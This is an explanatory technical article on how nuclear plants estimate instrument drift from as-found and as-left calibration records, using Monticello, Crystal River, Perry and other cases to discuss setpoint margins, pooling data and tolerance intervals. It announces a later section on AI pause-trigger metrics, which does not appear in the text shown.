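# Instrument drift analysis from as-found and as-left calibration records in nuclear plants, and its counterpart for AI trigger metrics

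## Reactor trip setpoints, calibration and the allowance for drift

A nuclear reactor's protection system has instruments that measure quantities such as pressure, water level and neutron flux, and logic that shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a fixed value. Engineers call the shutdown a trip or a scram. A channel is one line of this equipment, from a sensor to the logic, and its trip setpoint is the reading at which it acts. These instruments drift, meaning that their output for the same input slowly rises or falls over months without anyone adjusting them. Technicians therefore calibrate them periodically and record each one's reading before and after adjustment. Engineers use years of these records to estimate how far a type of instrument drifts, and since the early 1990s American plants have used the estimates to justify calibrating less often.

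### From the sensor to the trip

Setpoints are based on the plant's physical limits. The reactor vessel at the Hope Creek plant in New Jersey has a design pressure of 1,250 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), and the vessel's engineering code allows brief rises to 110 percent of that, or 1,375 psig. PSEG, the plant's owner, sets the safety limit at 1,325 psig in the steam dome at the top of the vessel because the weight of the water brings the pressure to 1,375 psig at the lowest point of the system.

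The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) opens with a regulation that requires a plant to choose its settings so that automatic action corrects a fault before the plant exceeds a safety limit. To check this, analysts simulate an accident and assume that the protective action begins when a measured quantity, such as pressure, reaches a stated value called the analytical limit. But a real instrument may read low at that moment and trigger the action late. So the plant sets the trip short of the analytical limit, by enough to cover the instrument's likely errors.

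Xcel Energy's April 2009 calculation, *Turbine Stop Valve Closure/Generator Load Reject Scram Bypass*, gives all the numbers for one instrument channel at Monticello, a boiling water reactor in Minnesota, and shows what each part of the setpoint's margin is for. Steam from the core drives the turbine directly, so when the turbine's stop valves slam shut, steam backs up and pressure in the vessel rises. The reactor therefore scrams when those valves close. At low power, bypass valves can carry the steam away, so the plant suppresses the scram. The plant measures power by the steam pressure in the turbine's first stage. When that pressure reaches the setpoint, a pressure switch closes a contact and a relay changes state, which re-enables the scram. The channel only enables the scram, and the plant classes its setpoint as non-safety-related, but the engineers calculated it with the method they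 use for safety-related setpoints.

The scram has to be in force by the time the reactor reaches 25 percent of full power. At that power the steam pressure is 125.3 psig, which is the analytical limit. Leave drift aside for the moment, and four errors could still make the switch act late: 6.0 psi for the accuracy that the manufacturer promises, 1.35 psi for calibration error, 3.8 psi for machining tolerances in the turbine, and 5.0 psi for reading a value off a printed curve. Independent errors seldom all point the same way at once, so the engineers square them, add the squares and take the root. They treat the result as two standard deviations, halve it, and multiply by 1.645, the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 percent of a normal distribution beyond it on one side:

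125.3 − (1.645 / 2) × √(6.0² + 1.35² + 3.8² + 5.0²) ≈ 118 psig

That is the allowable value, the limit on an as-found setting beyond which the channel no longer behaves as the setpoint calculation assumed. Then the engineers add one more term, 23.0 psi for drift:

125.3 − (1.645 / 2) × √(6.0² + 1.35² + 3.8² + 5.0² + 23.0²) ≈ 105 psig

Drift makes up 87 percent of the sum under the square root, and it alone lowers the highest acceptable setpoint from 118 to 105 psig. Two smaller deductions lower it further to 100.6 psig. One is made so that ordinary drift will seldom take the switch past the allowable value, and the other covers the tolerance within which technicians set the switch. The engineers chose a setpoint of 95 psig.

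The 23.0 psi is the drift allowance, the share of the setpoint margin that the plant reserves for drift between calibrations. It covers up to 30 months and is derived from the switches' own calibration history using a 95/95 tolerance interval (a band that, with 95 percent confidence, contains at least 95 percent of the population). Between 95 and 125.3 psig, the scram is already in force although the analysis does not yet require it, so a valve closure in that range would shut the reactor down unnecessarily. A larger allowance would lower the setpoint and widen that range.

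Early plants often left no allowance for drift. According to the preface of ISA's *Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2018), the standard that the NRC endorses, setpoints most often drifted out of compliance because they had been chosen with too little margin. Some were equal to the licence limit, so any drift in the wrong direction violated the licence. The NRC's *Issue 3* records that from 1976 to 1978 plants filed an average of 258 incident reports a year for drift beyond licence limits, 10 percent of all the incident reports they were required to file.

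The NRC still judged the danger very small. Plants have redundant channels, most safety functions respond to several different kinds of signal, and in a serious accident the measured quantities change so fast that a slightly displaced setpoint delays the response only slightly. Periodic testing also catches and corrects drift. The NRC conceded that the argument from redundancy has a weakness, since the duplicate instruments are identical, sense the same variable and work in the same conditions, and so may well drift together. The argument from periodic testing depends on the interval between tests, which plants later asked to change.

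### What a technician does

*A Review of Sensor Calibration Monitoring for Calibration Interval Extension* (Coble, Meyer and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual calibration procedure, based on the written instructions of American plants. Its example is a pressure transmitter, a sensor that turns pressure into an electrical signal. Technicians take the channel out of service, inspect the transmitter, and close valves to isolate it from the process. They connect a source of known pressure and a multimeter, apply pressures at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the range, and record the output at each. Sometimes they also take readings as they lower the pressure, because a sensor can read differently when pressure is falling than when it is rising.

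These first readings are the as-found values, which show what the instrument reads, or where it trips, before anyone adjusts it. The technicians compare them with the limits on the data sheet. If any reading is outside the limits, they adjust the transmitter until its outputs are within them, and the final readings are the as-left values. If no adjustment is needed, the as-left values are the same as the as-found values. The technicians then remove the test equipment, return the valves to their original positions and add the readings to the instrument's history. The sheet below comes from a real calibration at an American plant and shows the rising half of the test.

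| Pressure applied (psi) | Desired output (V) | As-found (V) | As-found limits (V) | As-left (V) | As-left limits (V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 0.198 | 0.196 | 0.182–0.215 | 0.200 | 0.194–0.203 |
| 335.4 | 0.397 | 0.392 | 0.380–0.413 | 0.397 | 0.392–0.401 |
| 660.4 | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.579–0.611 | 0.594 | 0.590–0.599 |
| 985.4 | 0.793 | 0.789 | 0.777–0.809 | 0.793 | 0.789–0.798 |
| 1,310.4 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.975–1.008 | 0.993 | 0.987–0.996 |

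All five as-found readings were low by 2 to 5 thousandths of a volt. They were well inside the as-found limits and also within the narrower as-left limits, with three exactly on the edge of the as-left range. The technician adjusted the transmitter anyway, which Coble and colleagues say sometimes happens. If the sheet had kept only the final readings, later readers would not have known that the transmitter had shifted.

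For a switch like Monticello's, the recorded value is the pressure at which the contact closes. The setpoint is 95 psig, with an as-left range of 93 to 97 psig and an as-found range of 73 to 117 psig. The as-found range is much wider because it allows for drift over a whole calibration interval. The engineers combined the 2 psi setting tolerance with the 23.0 psi drift allowance, got 23.1 psi, and used 22 psi. Rounding down is cautious because a malfunctioning instrument could go unnoticed if the as-found range were too wide.

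Suppose a technician finds the switch closing at 110 psig. It has drifted a long way, but within the calculated allowance, and the channel would still have worked as required. The technician resets it to between 93 and 97 psig. *RCIC System Instrumentation* (2004), part of the model licence conditions for one family of boiling water reactors, explains that the reset leaves room for further drift in the next interval. The same document defines the allowable value as the least conservative as-found setpoint at which a channel still counts as operable. If a safety-related channel is found beyond that value, the plant declares the instrument inoperable and takes the action its licence prescribes, according to the industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF).

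Plants no longer rely on the allowable value alone to judge instrument drift. Many older plants had set their allowable values without any consistent analysis of instrument errors, and the NRC now treats a two-sided as-found tolerance as the benchmark. An instrument that has drifted far in the harmless direction also falls outside this tolerance, and the plant must evaluate it before returning it to service.

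Temperature sensors need a different procedure because technicians cannot apply a known temperature to a sensor installed in the plant's piping. They wait until the whole coolant system is at one temperature, compare the 16 to 32 resistance thermometers of a typical pressurized water reactor with one another, and replace or recalibrate any that disagree with the rest.

### Refuelling outages and the 24-month cycle

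A plant cannot do all this calibration whenever it likes, because the work takes a protection channel out of service, some of the instruments are inside the containment building, where workers are exposed to radiation, and a mistake can disturb a running reactor. At Monticello, the logic that chooses where to inject emergency cooling water had no provision for testing during operation. NMC, which then ran the plant, called such testing an unacceptable risk because it could set off a transient and make the safety systems respond unnecessarily. If a test would harm safety at power, the NRC's guidance is to postpone it until the reactor is shut down, which in practice usually means the next refuelling outage.

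Calibration can prolong an outage, which is expensive. Coble and colleagues cite an informal industry survey from 2010 that put the cost of a single calibration at $3,000 to $6,000 and the number required by a typical plant's licence at 50 to 150. They also report that more than 90 percent of transmitters stay within their acceptance criteria over a fuel cycle, so most calibrations only confirm that the transmitter was still acceptable. Pressure surges during the test can also damage a transmitter, and technicians sometimes leave a valve in the wrong position afterwards.

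The standard interval used to be 18 months. NRC's *Surveillance Intervals in Standard Technical Specifications* (1983), a letter to all reactor owners, describes how senior staff chose that figure after talking to reactor and fuel vendors, based on operating experience and the knowledge that some reactors would refuel every 18 months. The letter cites no measurement of drift. Because outages do not always start on time, the licence conditions also let a plant extend any interval by a grace period of 25 percent, so 18 months could become 22.5. At the time, a second rule capped three consecutive intervals at 3.25 times the nominal one, or 58.5 months, so that a plant could not use the full grace period every time. Several owners had asked for longer intervals, but the NRC turned them down except for rare one-time changes.

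Eight years later, the NRC had changed its position because better fuel let reactors run for 24 months between refuellings. Calibrating an instrument every 18 months would have meant a shutdown in the middle of the cycle or a risky test at power. NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991), known as Generic Letter 91-04, let plants extend these intervals to 24 months. The 25 percent grace period stayed, so the longest permitted interval rose from 22.5 months to 30. By then, the cap on three consecutive intervals was already being removed from licences. For most tests, owners had only to show that the effect on safety was small, but the NRC asked for seven actions for calibrations because the setpoint calculations had assumed a certain amount of drift and a longer interval might produce more.

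Plants are still making the change. The NRC approved it for Hope Creek in July 2025, and NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025) names Fermi 2 and Prairie Island as plants that had already made it. To make it at Monticello, the owner had to revise some allowable values as well as the schedule.

A plant that has calibrated every 18 months has plenty of records for intervals of about that length and hardly any for 30 months. Its transmitters' good record over a single cycle does not show how they will drift over a longer one. Manufacturers cannot always supply the missing data, and the figures they do quote can be hard to extrapolate. The NRC gives the example of a transmitter with a specified drift of 0.25 percent of span per six months, in a plant that will calibrate it after 24. The plant's allowance depends on how the drift accumulates, which the data sheet does not specify. If the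 drift continues in one direction, the four six-month figures add up to 1 percent. If each period's drift is independent of the others, the square root of the sum of their squares is 0.5 percent.

Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant's *Instrument Drift Analysis, Barksdale B2T-A12SS Pressure Switches* covers eight switches of one model, including the four that sense turbine pressure. Its stated purpose is to extrapolate drift from the existing 18-month interval, with its grace period, to a maximum of 30 months. The problem is how to use records from shorter intervals to show that an instrument will stay within its allowance for that long.

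Proposed triggers for pausing AI development also depend on a measured value crossing a threshold. The last third of the text covers how those measurements can drift and what a calibration record for them would need to contain.

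## What the difference between as-found and as-left readings measures

Engineers estimate drift by subtraction. For each interval between calibrations, the result is the observed drift:

observed drift = as-found value − previous as-left value

Nobody adjusts the instrument between the as-left reading of one calibration and the as-found reading of the next, but the difference can still come from several things besides drift. In the 1990s, plant owners and the NRC disagreed over how to treat these other causes.

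### The Monticello record

The 2003 drift analysis by Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant prints every reading behind its result, from 1971 to 2003. Besides the four turbine-pressure switches, its eight Barksdale switches include four that sense pressure in the reactor and control a different scram bypass. Technicians can set any of the eight between 50 and 1,200 psig, a span of 1,150 psi. These are the last seven calibrations of one reactor-pressure switch, PS-2-3-51A:

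| Date | Months since last calibration | As-found (psig) | As-left (psig) | Observed drift (psi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1993 | 22.0 | 588 | 596 | −11 |
| October 1994 | 18.8 | 608 | 596 | +12 |
| May 1996 | 18.9 | 582 | 596 | −14 |
| April 1998 | 23.0 | 598 | 598 | +2 |
| February 2000 | 21.8 | 593 | 581 | −5 |
| November 2001 | 21.8 | 583 | 583 | +2 |
| May 2003 | 17.1 | 585 | 585 | +2 |

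In October 1994 the technician left the switch closing at 596 psig. In May 1996 the next technician found it closing at 582 psig. The observed drift is 582 − 596 = −14 psi, or −1.2 percent of span, over 18.9 months.

In February 2000 the switch's as-found value was 593 psi, and the technician turned it down by 12 psi, to 581. In November 2001, 21.8 months later, the as-found value was 583, so the switch had risen by 2 psi. Comparing the two as-found values would wrongly give a fall of 10 psi, because that difference includes the technician's adjustment.

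For the same reason, the calculation still works when a plant changes its setpoint. Technicians left the turbine switches at about 235 psig in 1971, 200 from 1972, 175 from 1987 and about 125 from late 1998. In October 1987, a technician found switch PS-5-14A at 194 psig, 17 months after a colleague had left it at 200, so the observed drift was −6 psi. The technician then reset it to 175. In August 1989 it closed at 184, a drift of +9 psi. Neither drift figure includes the 19 psi reset. The calculation assumes, however, that a switch drifts by similar amounts wherever it is set.

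Each difference needs two usable readings. The engineers could not read the as-found value of one turbine switch for January 1972, so they could not calculate the difference for the interval ending that month. The eight switches gave 210 differences over intervals from 0.3 to 24.9 months. The mean is −0.59 psi, which the plant treated as no drift bias, and the standard deviation is 8.22 psi. The largest rise is 25 psi, and the largest fall is 18 psi.

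Plants express drift in different units. Florida Power Corporation's *Technical Specification Change Request No. 202, Supplement 1* (1995), a letter about the Crystal River 3 plant, uses a percentage of span. FENOC's *Response to Request for Additional Information Related to a License Amendment* (2000), written for the Perry plant in Ohio, normally does the same for transmitters but uses pressure units for switches, because a switch has no realistic span. A Barksdale switch acts at a single pressure, which technicians can set within a 1,150 psi range. A 14 psi shift is 1.2 percent of that range but 11 percent of a 125 psig setting.

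The as-found reading is useful only if it is taken first. *Regulatory Positions on Safety Related Setpoints and Instrumentation Uncertainty of Wolsong Units* (Zhu, Lee and colleagues, 2000) describes the Korean regulator's requirement that technicians take as-found data on the first sweep in the direction that matters, and that the plant keep records that allow comparison with the previous as-left value. In December 1998, nine of the twelve steam generator level transmitters in one shutdown system at Wolsong Unit 2 were outside their allowable values. Neither the plant nor the regulator fully understood the problem at the time, because they had trouble obtaining the calibration data. When the as-found data became fully available in August 1999, they showed the same fault in eight transmitters at Unit 2, eight at Unit 3 and six at Unit 4.

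The difference also shows only the net change between calibrations. A switch whose setpoint rose 20 psi and then returned would show no drift. NIST, the American standards institute, recommends tracking an instrument more closely by measuring two or more stable reference objects, called check standards, every day for a period such as a month and plotting the results. According to its handbook, drift rarely continues for long at the same rate and in the same direction. Plants cannot calibrate a reactor's protection channels daily, so they use the readings at the start and end of each calibration interval.

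### True drift and measurement error

Entergy's *Instrument Performance Monitoring and Drift Trending and Analysis* (2013), a standard for the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi, defines drift as a change in output between calibrations that has nothing to do with the process or the surroundings. The subtraction picks up much more than that. Indiana Michigan Power's *License Amendment Request* (2004), for the D.C. Cook plant, lists what else can enter:

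- the instrument's own failure to repeat a reading exactly
- errors in the test equipment
- differences between technicians
- changes in air temperature or supply voltage
- radiation, humidity and vibration
- faulty installation

Temperature can matter if a plant calibrates some instruments in summer at 90°F and others in winter at 40°F.

A simple model separates the two parts. Let T₀ be the pressure at which the switch truly closes when the technician leaves it, and e₀ the error in that reading. Let T₁ and e₁ be the same quantities at the next calibration. Then:

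as-left value = T₀ + e₀

as-found value = T₁ + e₁

observed drift = (T₁ − T₀) + (e₁ − e₀)

The first bracket is the true drift and the second is measurement error. If the errors are independent of each other and of the drift, and equally scattered on both occasions, their variances add:

variance of observed drift = variance of true drift + 2 × variance of measurement error

The factor of two comes from using two readings in each difference. An error that is the same in both readings cancels, so a gauge that always reads 3 psi high adds no error to the difference. Errors that the two readings only partly share cancel in part, and the factor is then less than two.

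Monticello's shortest intervals show that the second term is real. In March 1973 a technician left switch PS-2-3-51C at 600 psig, and 1.1 months later it closed at 619. That April a technician left PS-2-3-51A at 600, and 0.8 months later it closed at 612. The 23 differences from intervals of about a month or less (0.9 months on average) have a standard deviation of 5.46 psi. If the switches drifted that far every month, the standard deviation would reach about 25 psi after 19 months, but the 96 differences from intervals of about that length have a standard deviation of only 8.5 psi. So most of the scatter at one month does not build up over time, as one would expect of measurement error.

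The size of the scatter is also plausible. The plant's 2009 setpoint calculation allows 6.0 psi for accuracy and 1.35 psi for calibration error, both at two standard deviations. The difference between two readings with errors of that size would have a standard deviation of about 4.3 psi even if the switch had not drifted.

If all the short-interval scatter is measurement error, it accounts for about 44 percent of the variance in the whole record (5.46² out of 8.22²). The standard deviation would then be about 3.9 psi for the error in a single reading and about 6 psi for true drift between calibrations. These figures are rough, and leaving out the single +19 psi difference lowers the share to about 25 percent. Seven of the 23 short-interval differences are exactly zero, including those of three turbine switches that technicians left at 175 psig in April 1991 and found at 175 nine days later.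 Measurement error was probably small on some occasions, perhaps when the same people used the same gauge, and large on others.

The order of the differences gives a second sign of measurement error. In the table above, −11 is followed by +12 and then by −14. Over the whole history of that switch, 23 of the 26 pairs of neighbouring differences have opposite signs, where independent differences would give about 13. A faulty gauge reading would produce this pattern. If the gauge read 12 psi high in October 1994, a switch still closing at 596 psig would have seemed to close at 608. The technician would have turned the switch down until the gauge showed 596, so that it actually closed at 584. An accurate gauge in 1996 would have read 584. The record would show +12 followed by −12, although the switch had not drifted.

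The actual figures were +12 and −14. The other seven switches also read high in October 1994, which suggests a shared cause. Creep back toward the old setting after adjustment would not explain the sequence, because a switch turned down from 608 to 596 would have crept up again, and this one closed below 596.

In this example, the gauge error leads the technician to move the actual trip point by 12 psi, and it stays there until the next calibration. The setpoint margin has to cover that displacement whether or not analysts count it as drift.

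### Charging every error to drift

In October 1995, NRC staff questioned the drift studies Florida Power was using to support extending calibration intervals at Crystal River 3 to 24 months. In its reply, Florida Power acknowledged that the difference between as-found and as-left values also includes the effects of test equipment error, temperature differences, vibration, difficulty reading the instrument and the individual technician's technique. Its setpoint calculations already had separate terms for all of these except technique. The company still treated the whole difference as drift, and called this conservative because it made the drift figure larger than the true drift.

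Because of this overlap, a plant may count the same error twice, once as part of drift and once as a separate term. In *Calculation of Instrument Loop Errors in Special Safety Systems of CANDU Reactors*, Russomanno, Basu and Rennick treated the full difference between as-found and as-left readings at the Bruce A and B stations in Ontario as drift, then added separate terms for as-left error and test equipment error. They knew that the difference could contain other errors, but concluded that separating them would not make the result more accurate.

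The effect of this overlap depends on the size of the terms, because engineers add their squares. Monticello's 2009 calculation has the same overlap, because its 23.0 psi drift allowance comes from calibration records. Removing the separate terms for accuracy and calibration error would raise the highest setpoint only from 105.0 to 105.7 psig, before the two small final deductions.

For one group of transmitters at Bruce, Russomanno and colleagues calculated an error of 1.66 percent of span from field data, compared with 1.00 percent from the manufacturer's figures. They suggested that test equipment error might explain a significant part of the gap. Removing the separate test equipment term of 0.43 percent lowers the field figure only to 1.61 percent. Even if the difference between as-found and as-left readings contains that error twice more, removing all three contributions leaves about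 1.49 percent, so double counting explains at most about a quarter of the gap.

An inflated drift figure errs on the safe side in a setpoint calculation, because it moves the trip further from the analytical limit. In an as-found tolerance, it can let a deteriorating instrument pass. Under the industry guidance that Entergy follows, this tolerance normally combines reference accuracy, drift and test equipment error. A drift figure taken from calibration records already includes the other two, so combining all three counts them twice and makes the tolerance too wide.

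The NRC staff raised a different objection in 1997, when they reviewed a guideline on calibration data by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute. Monticello, Perry and D.C. Cook all used some form of EPRI's method. According to the extracts that FENOC reproduces, the staff accepted that the other errors are hard to separate from drift. They did not think this justified merging the allowances, because the separate allowances also cover differences between calibration conditions and the conditions in which the instrument has to work. They added that combining other uncertainties with drift could hide any growth of drift over time, and that nobody should combine them before testing for such growth.

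The variance formula shows how this can happen. Suppose measurement error contributes a constant standard deviation of 5.5 psi to the differences, while true drift has a standard deviation of 4 psi at a short interval and 6 psi at a longer one. The standard deviation of the observed differences rises from 6.8 to 8.1 psi, an increase of only a fifth, although that of true drift rises by half. With 50 differences at each interval, a standard test at the 5 percent level would not detect the change.

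Indiana Michigan Power conceded in its guideline that the combined errors may mask true time-dependent drift. It added that the masked drift could be negligible compared with the other errors. That may be true after 18 months but may not be after 30, because the drift may keep growing while measurement error stays the same.

FENOC replied that the staff's order of work was impossible because the errors are already in the readings when the technician writes them down, so no analyst can remove them before testing for growth. FENOC tested the raw differences and said that their behaviour over time was what mattered, since the setpoint has to cover the whole calibration process. To avoid double counting, it compared the result with the matching group of terms in the setpoint calculation, including test equipment error and setting tolerance, and left out nearly all the environmental terms.

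FENOC was right that nobody can split an individual difference into its parts, but a plant can estimate the average size of the measurement error from repeat calibrations a few days or weeks apart, as the Monticello record allows. Florida Power's claim that it is conservative to attribute the whole difference to drift holds for intervals as long as those in the record. For a longer interval, it holds if the engineers assume that the whole figure grows with time. If measurement error hides the growth and they carry the old figure over unchanged, the allowance may be too small.

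### Other ways of taking the difference

A plant can also subtract the setpoint from the as-found value, which requires no as-left record. The result equals the observed drift plus the difference between the previous as-left value and the setpoint. The NRC staff accepted this method as an alternative and considered it more conservative because it gives higher estimates of drift.

Measuring drift from the setpoint instead of the as-left value does not always give higher estimates. From October 1998 to May 2003, Monticello's four turbine switches had a setpoint of about 125 psig, and technicians left them within about 1 psi of it. Over the three calibration intervals in that period, the typical size (root mean square) of the twelve differences is 8.7 psi measured from the as-left value and 8.5 psi measured from the setpoint. The choice of method matters more where technicians don't adjust an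 instrument that is within a wide tolerance, because measuring from the setpoint then counts an old offset as new drift at every calibration. An analyst using the setpoint also has to know which one was in force on each date, and the turbine switches' setpoint changed several times.

Another method is for instruments that technicians check at several points. The analyst calculates the difference at each point and keeps only the largest, called the worst-case as-found minus as-left value. An excerpt from the Bruce database shows the effect. The transmitter's output runs from 4 to 20 milliamperes (mA), a span of 16 mA:

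| Point in the range | As-left, April 1979 (mA) | As-found, June 1980 (mA) | Difference (mA) | Percent of span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 3.86 | −0.14 | −0.9 |
| 25% | 8.00 | 7.72 | −0.28 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 12.00 | 11.55 | −0.45 | −2.8 |
| 75% | 16.00 | 15.37 | −0.63 | −3.9 |
| 100% | 20.00 | 19.17 | −0.83 | −5.2 |

The worst case is 5.2 percent of span, at the top of the range. If this transmitter were used for a trip set at 25 percent of the range, the relevant change would be 1.8 percent. The NRC staff also considered the worst-case method acceptable because it gives higher estimates. If a plant combines the points of a calibration into one value, the staff wanted that value to represent the instrument near the point where it performs its function, which for a reactor trip is the trip setpoint.

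Florida Power opposed using worst-case values. It argued that choosing the largest difference each time tends to select readings in which a bad gauge, a temperature change or a knock to the instrument added most to the apparent drift. The setpoint calculation already allows for most of those errors, so the worst-case method could count them twice. Florida Power warned that the larger drift figures could cause unnecessary trips, reduce operating margin and push setpoints towards the ends of the instruments' ranges. It had called the same overlap conservative when defending its own method, and accepted some double counting as a safety margin, but thought the worst-case method added too much.

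Indiana Michigan Power compared the methods for D.C. Cook and chose as-found minus as-left because its results represented the data better. FENOC used worst-case values at Perry only for instruments with too few records for even simple statistics. If the largest difference was within the existing drift allowance, FENOC took the allowance as the limit for the current interval and assumed that drift would grow over the longer interval.

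## Pooling records and counting independent observations

An instrument calibrated every 18 months gives about seven as-found minus as-left differences in ten years. Under Indiana Michigan Power's guideline for D.C. Cook, an analyst needs at least 30 differences to proceed without extra justification and should not analyze fewer than 20. One instrument would take 45 years to supply 30, so plants pool the records of similar instruments and treat them as samples from one population. They then have to decide how similar the instruments must be and how many independent observations the pool contains.

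### The 95/95 tolerance interval

If drift follows a normal distribution and engineers know its true standard deviation, they can multiply that by 1.96 and get a band, centred on the mean, that contains 95 percent of all drifts. In practice they have only an estimate from a sample, and the estimate may be too low by luck. So they multiply by a larger factor, chosen so that 95 samples out of 100 would give a band containing at least 95 percent of the population. A small sample estimates the standard deviation poorly and needs a large factor. These values come from the table in Indiana Michigan Power's guideline:

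| Observations | 95/95 factor |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.079 |
| 10 | 3.379 |
| 30 | 2.549 |
| 50 | 2.379 |
| 100 | 2.233 |
| 200 | 2.143 |
| 1,000 | 2.036 |
| Unlimited | 1.960 |

Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant applied the factor for 200 to its 210 differences, whose standard deviation was 8.22 psi:

8.22 × 2.143 = 17.6 psi

Of the 210 differences, 202 (96 percent) lie within 17.6 psi of zero. A single switch with 27 differences would have needed a factor of 2.595, so pooling lowered the factor by 17 percent. Most of the benefit comes from the first hundred or so observations, and going from 200 to 1,000 would lower the factor by only another 5 percent.

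Pooling also saves work, because one drift calculation can serve many setpoints. To support the longer cycle at Grand Gulf, Entergy issued 24 new drift calculations and revised 42 setpoint calculations.

### Which instruments belong together

Analysts usually start by grouping instruments by manufacturer and model. Indiana Michigan Power would not combine Rosemount and Foxboro transmitters, because they work on different principles and one type could mask a trend in the other. Analysts may group transmitters of one model with different ranges if they check that the transmitters perform alike, since a model may behave differently at 5 psi and at 3,000 psi. Under the guideline, calibration conditions should also be similar. The guideline allows data from other plants but does not recommend using them, because older industry records may not describe how technicians took the readings.

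In the extracts that FENOC reproduces, the NRC staff gave further reasons to separate instruments. Instruments in a group should experience similar environments and process effects. A change in the manufacturing method, the design of the sensing element or the maker's quality assurance programme is a reason to consider splitting a group. Analysts may also divide a group by age to see whether older instruments drift more.

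Splitting records into smaller groups can also hide drift. When FENOC's design guide sorted instruments into levels of rigour, the NRC objected that small groups weaken the statistical tests and make real trends harder to see. FENOC replied that it computed the statistics on the whole set first and used the levels only to choose the factor. Calibration frequency is a particularly bad reason to split. If instruments calibrated monthly scatter differently from those calibrated every 18 months, the difference may be the growth of drift over time that the analysis is meant to find, and separating them would hide it. Both FENOC and Indiana Michigan Power therefore kept such instruments together, and FENOC did so even where a statistical test suggested two populations.

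### Testing a grouping

Welch's t test asks whether two groups have the same mean drift, without assuming that they have the same scatter. With means x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and n₁ and n₂ observations, the statistic is:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

The critical value depends on the degrees of freedom, which are roughly the amount of independent information in the two samples. Welch's test has its own formula for the degrees of freedom, which FENOC left out of its submission and supplied when the NRC asked.

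The F test compares the scatter of two groups by dividing the larger variance by the smaller and checking whether the ratio exceeds what chance would normally produce. This test matters more than the t test for a drift allowance, because most instruments have a mean drift near zero, and two types with very different scatter can easily pass a comparison of means. FENOC described checking its groupings with the t test alone. The NRC staff wanted both tests when a plant borrowed data from elsewhere.

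Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant ran both on its two sets of four switches. The last two rows below are calculated from its data, using factors from the published table.

| | Reactor-pressure switches | Turbine switches | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | 106 | 104 | 210 |
| Mean (psi) | −0.95 | −0.22 | −0.59 |
| Standard deviation (psi) | 7.52 | 8.90 | 8.22 |
| 95/95 interval (psi) | ±16.7 | ±19.8 | ±17.6 |
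| Differences beyond ±17.6 psi | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The data sets passed the t-test for equal means, with a t of −0.64 against limits of ±1.97, but failed the F-test for equal variances, with an F of 1.40 against a limit of 1.38. The spreadsheet automatically returned "No" for whether the data sets could be combined, but the engineers combined them anyway.

They reasoned that the two sets had barely failed the F test and that the switches had the same manufacturer, model and adjustable range, with similar surroundings and settings. They saw no plausible engineering explanation for the sets being incompatible, which was enough under the plant's procedure to justify pooling them. Indiana Michigan Power similarly tells analysts to combine groups "despite the results of the t-Test" if they can find no such explanation.

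The engineers could have made the statistical part of this defence stronger. They used the 5 percent limit for a one-sided test, but they always divided the larger variance by the smaller, which makes the test two-sided and doubles the false alarm rate to 10 percent. For a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the limit would be about 1.47, and the switches would have passed.

The claim that the settings are similar is weak. In 2003 one group was set at 582 psig and the other at 125 psig. The two groups also sense different pressures in different buildings, and the analysis notes that their service conditions differ. None of these differences explains why the turbine switches scatter more, but each was a possible reason to separate the groups. Pooling groups unless someone can name a cause also makes the tests much less useful, because it disregards a failed test when the cause is still unknown,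 which is when the result is most useful.

Pooling gave the turbine switches a band of 17.6 psi, compared with 19.8 psi from their own record. Six of their 104 differences lie outside the pooled band, so it covers 94 percent of their record and 98 percent of the other group's. The plant later scaled the pooled band up to 22.2 psi for a 30-month interval, just inside the existing 23.0 psi allowance for the turbine switches. Scaling their own 19.8 psi in the same proportion gives about 25 psi, which exceeds the allowance. Pooling was therefore part of the reason the plant concluded that its setpoint calculations needed no revision.

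### Checking for a normal distribution

The 95/95 factors assume that drift is normally distributed, so plants test for normality, and at Monticello Nuclear Generating Plant two tests gave conflicting results. The chi-squared test sorts the differences into bins, here twelve, and compares the count in each with the count expected from a normal distribution. The result was 19.52 with nine degrees of freedom, a mismatch that would occur by chance only 1.9 percent of the time, so the engineers recorded a rejection. Sixteen differences fell between about −17 and −13 psi, where nine would be expected, and too few fell just below the mean. The D-prime test puts the values in order and compares a weighted sum of them with their overall scatter. The result was 855.6, inside the accepted range of 844.3 to 868.7. The plant relied on D-prime, mentioned only that test in its conclusions, and applied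 no correction. If D-prime had failed too, the next step would have been a coverage analysis, which Florida Power Corporation describes as checking whether a normal distribution bounds the data. At Monticello, 96 percent of the differences fall inside the band, which is somewhat reassuring, but seven of the eight outside it are rises, the unsafe direction for the turbine switches.

### Nine readings from one calibration

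The factor also depends on the number of observations and assumes they are independent. Checking a transmitter at five points on the way up and four on the way down gives nine readings, but if the transmitter's output has shifted, most of them shift together. In the Bruce record in the previous section, the five differences ran from −0.14 to −0.83 mA in nearly equal steps. They reflect one change in one instrument, so they are not five independent observations.

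According to the NRC staff, calibration points are probably correlated if the standard deviation of drift follows a line across them. An analyst should then combine the points from each calibration into a single value, which reduces the count to one-fifth for five-point calibrations or one-ninth for nine-point calibrations. For twelve calibrations with five points each, the count falls from 60 to 12 and the tolerance factor rises from 2.333 to 3.162, which makes the band 36 percent wider.

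Florida Power Corporation averaged the repeated readings at 25, 50 and 75 percent and normally entered the remaining five points separately. It agreed that in many cases the points might not be independent, and that a fully valid analysis would need them to be. It defended the practice partly because the records were short, since Crystal River 3 had replaced most of the instruments after it started up. The study of its reactor building pressure switches, for example, had 16 readings from four switches. Counting fewer points would raise the factor and inflate the drift figure, with the same drawbacks that the company saw in using worst-case values. The company also argued that the instruments had nearly always stayed within tolerance, so their performance gave no reason for extra conservatism, and that later monitoring would reveal a faulty method.

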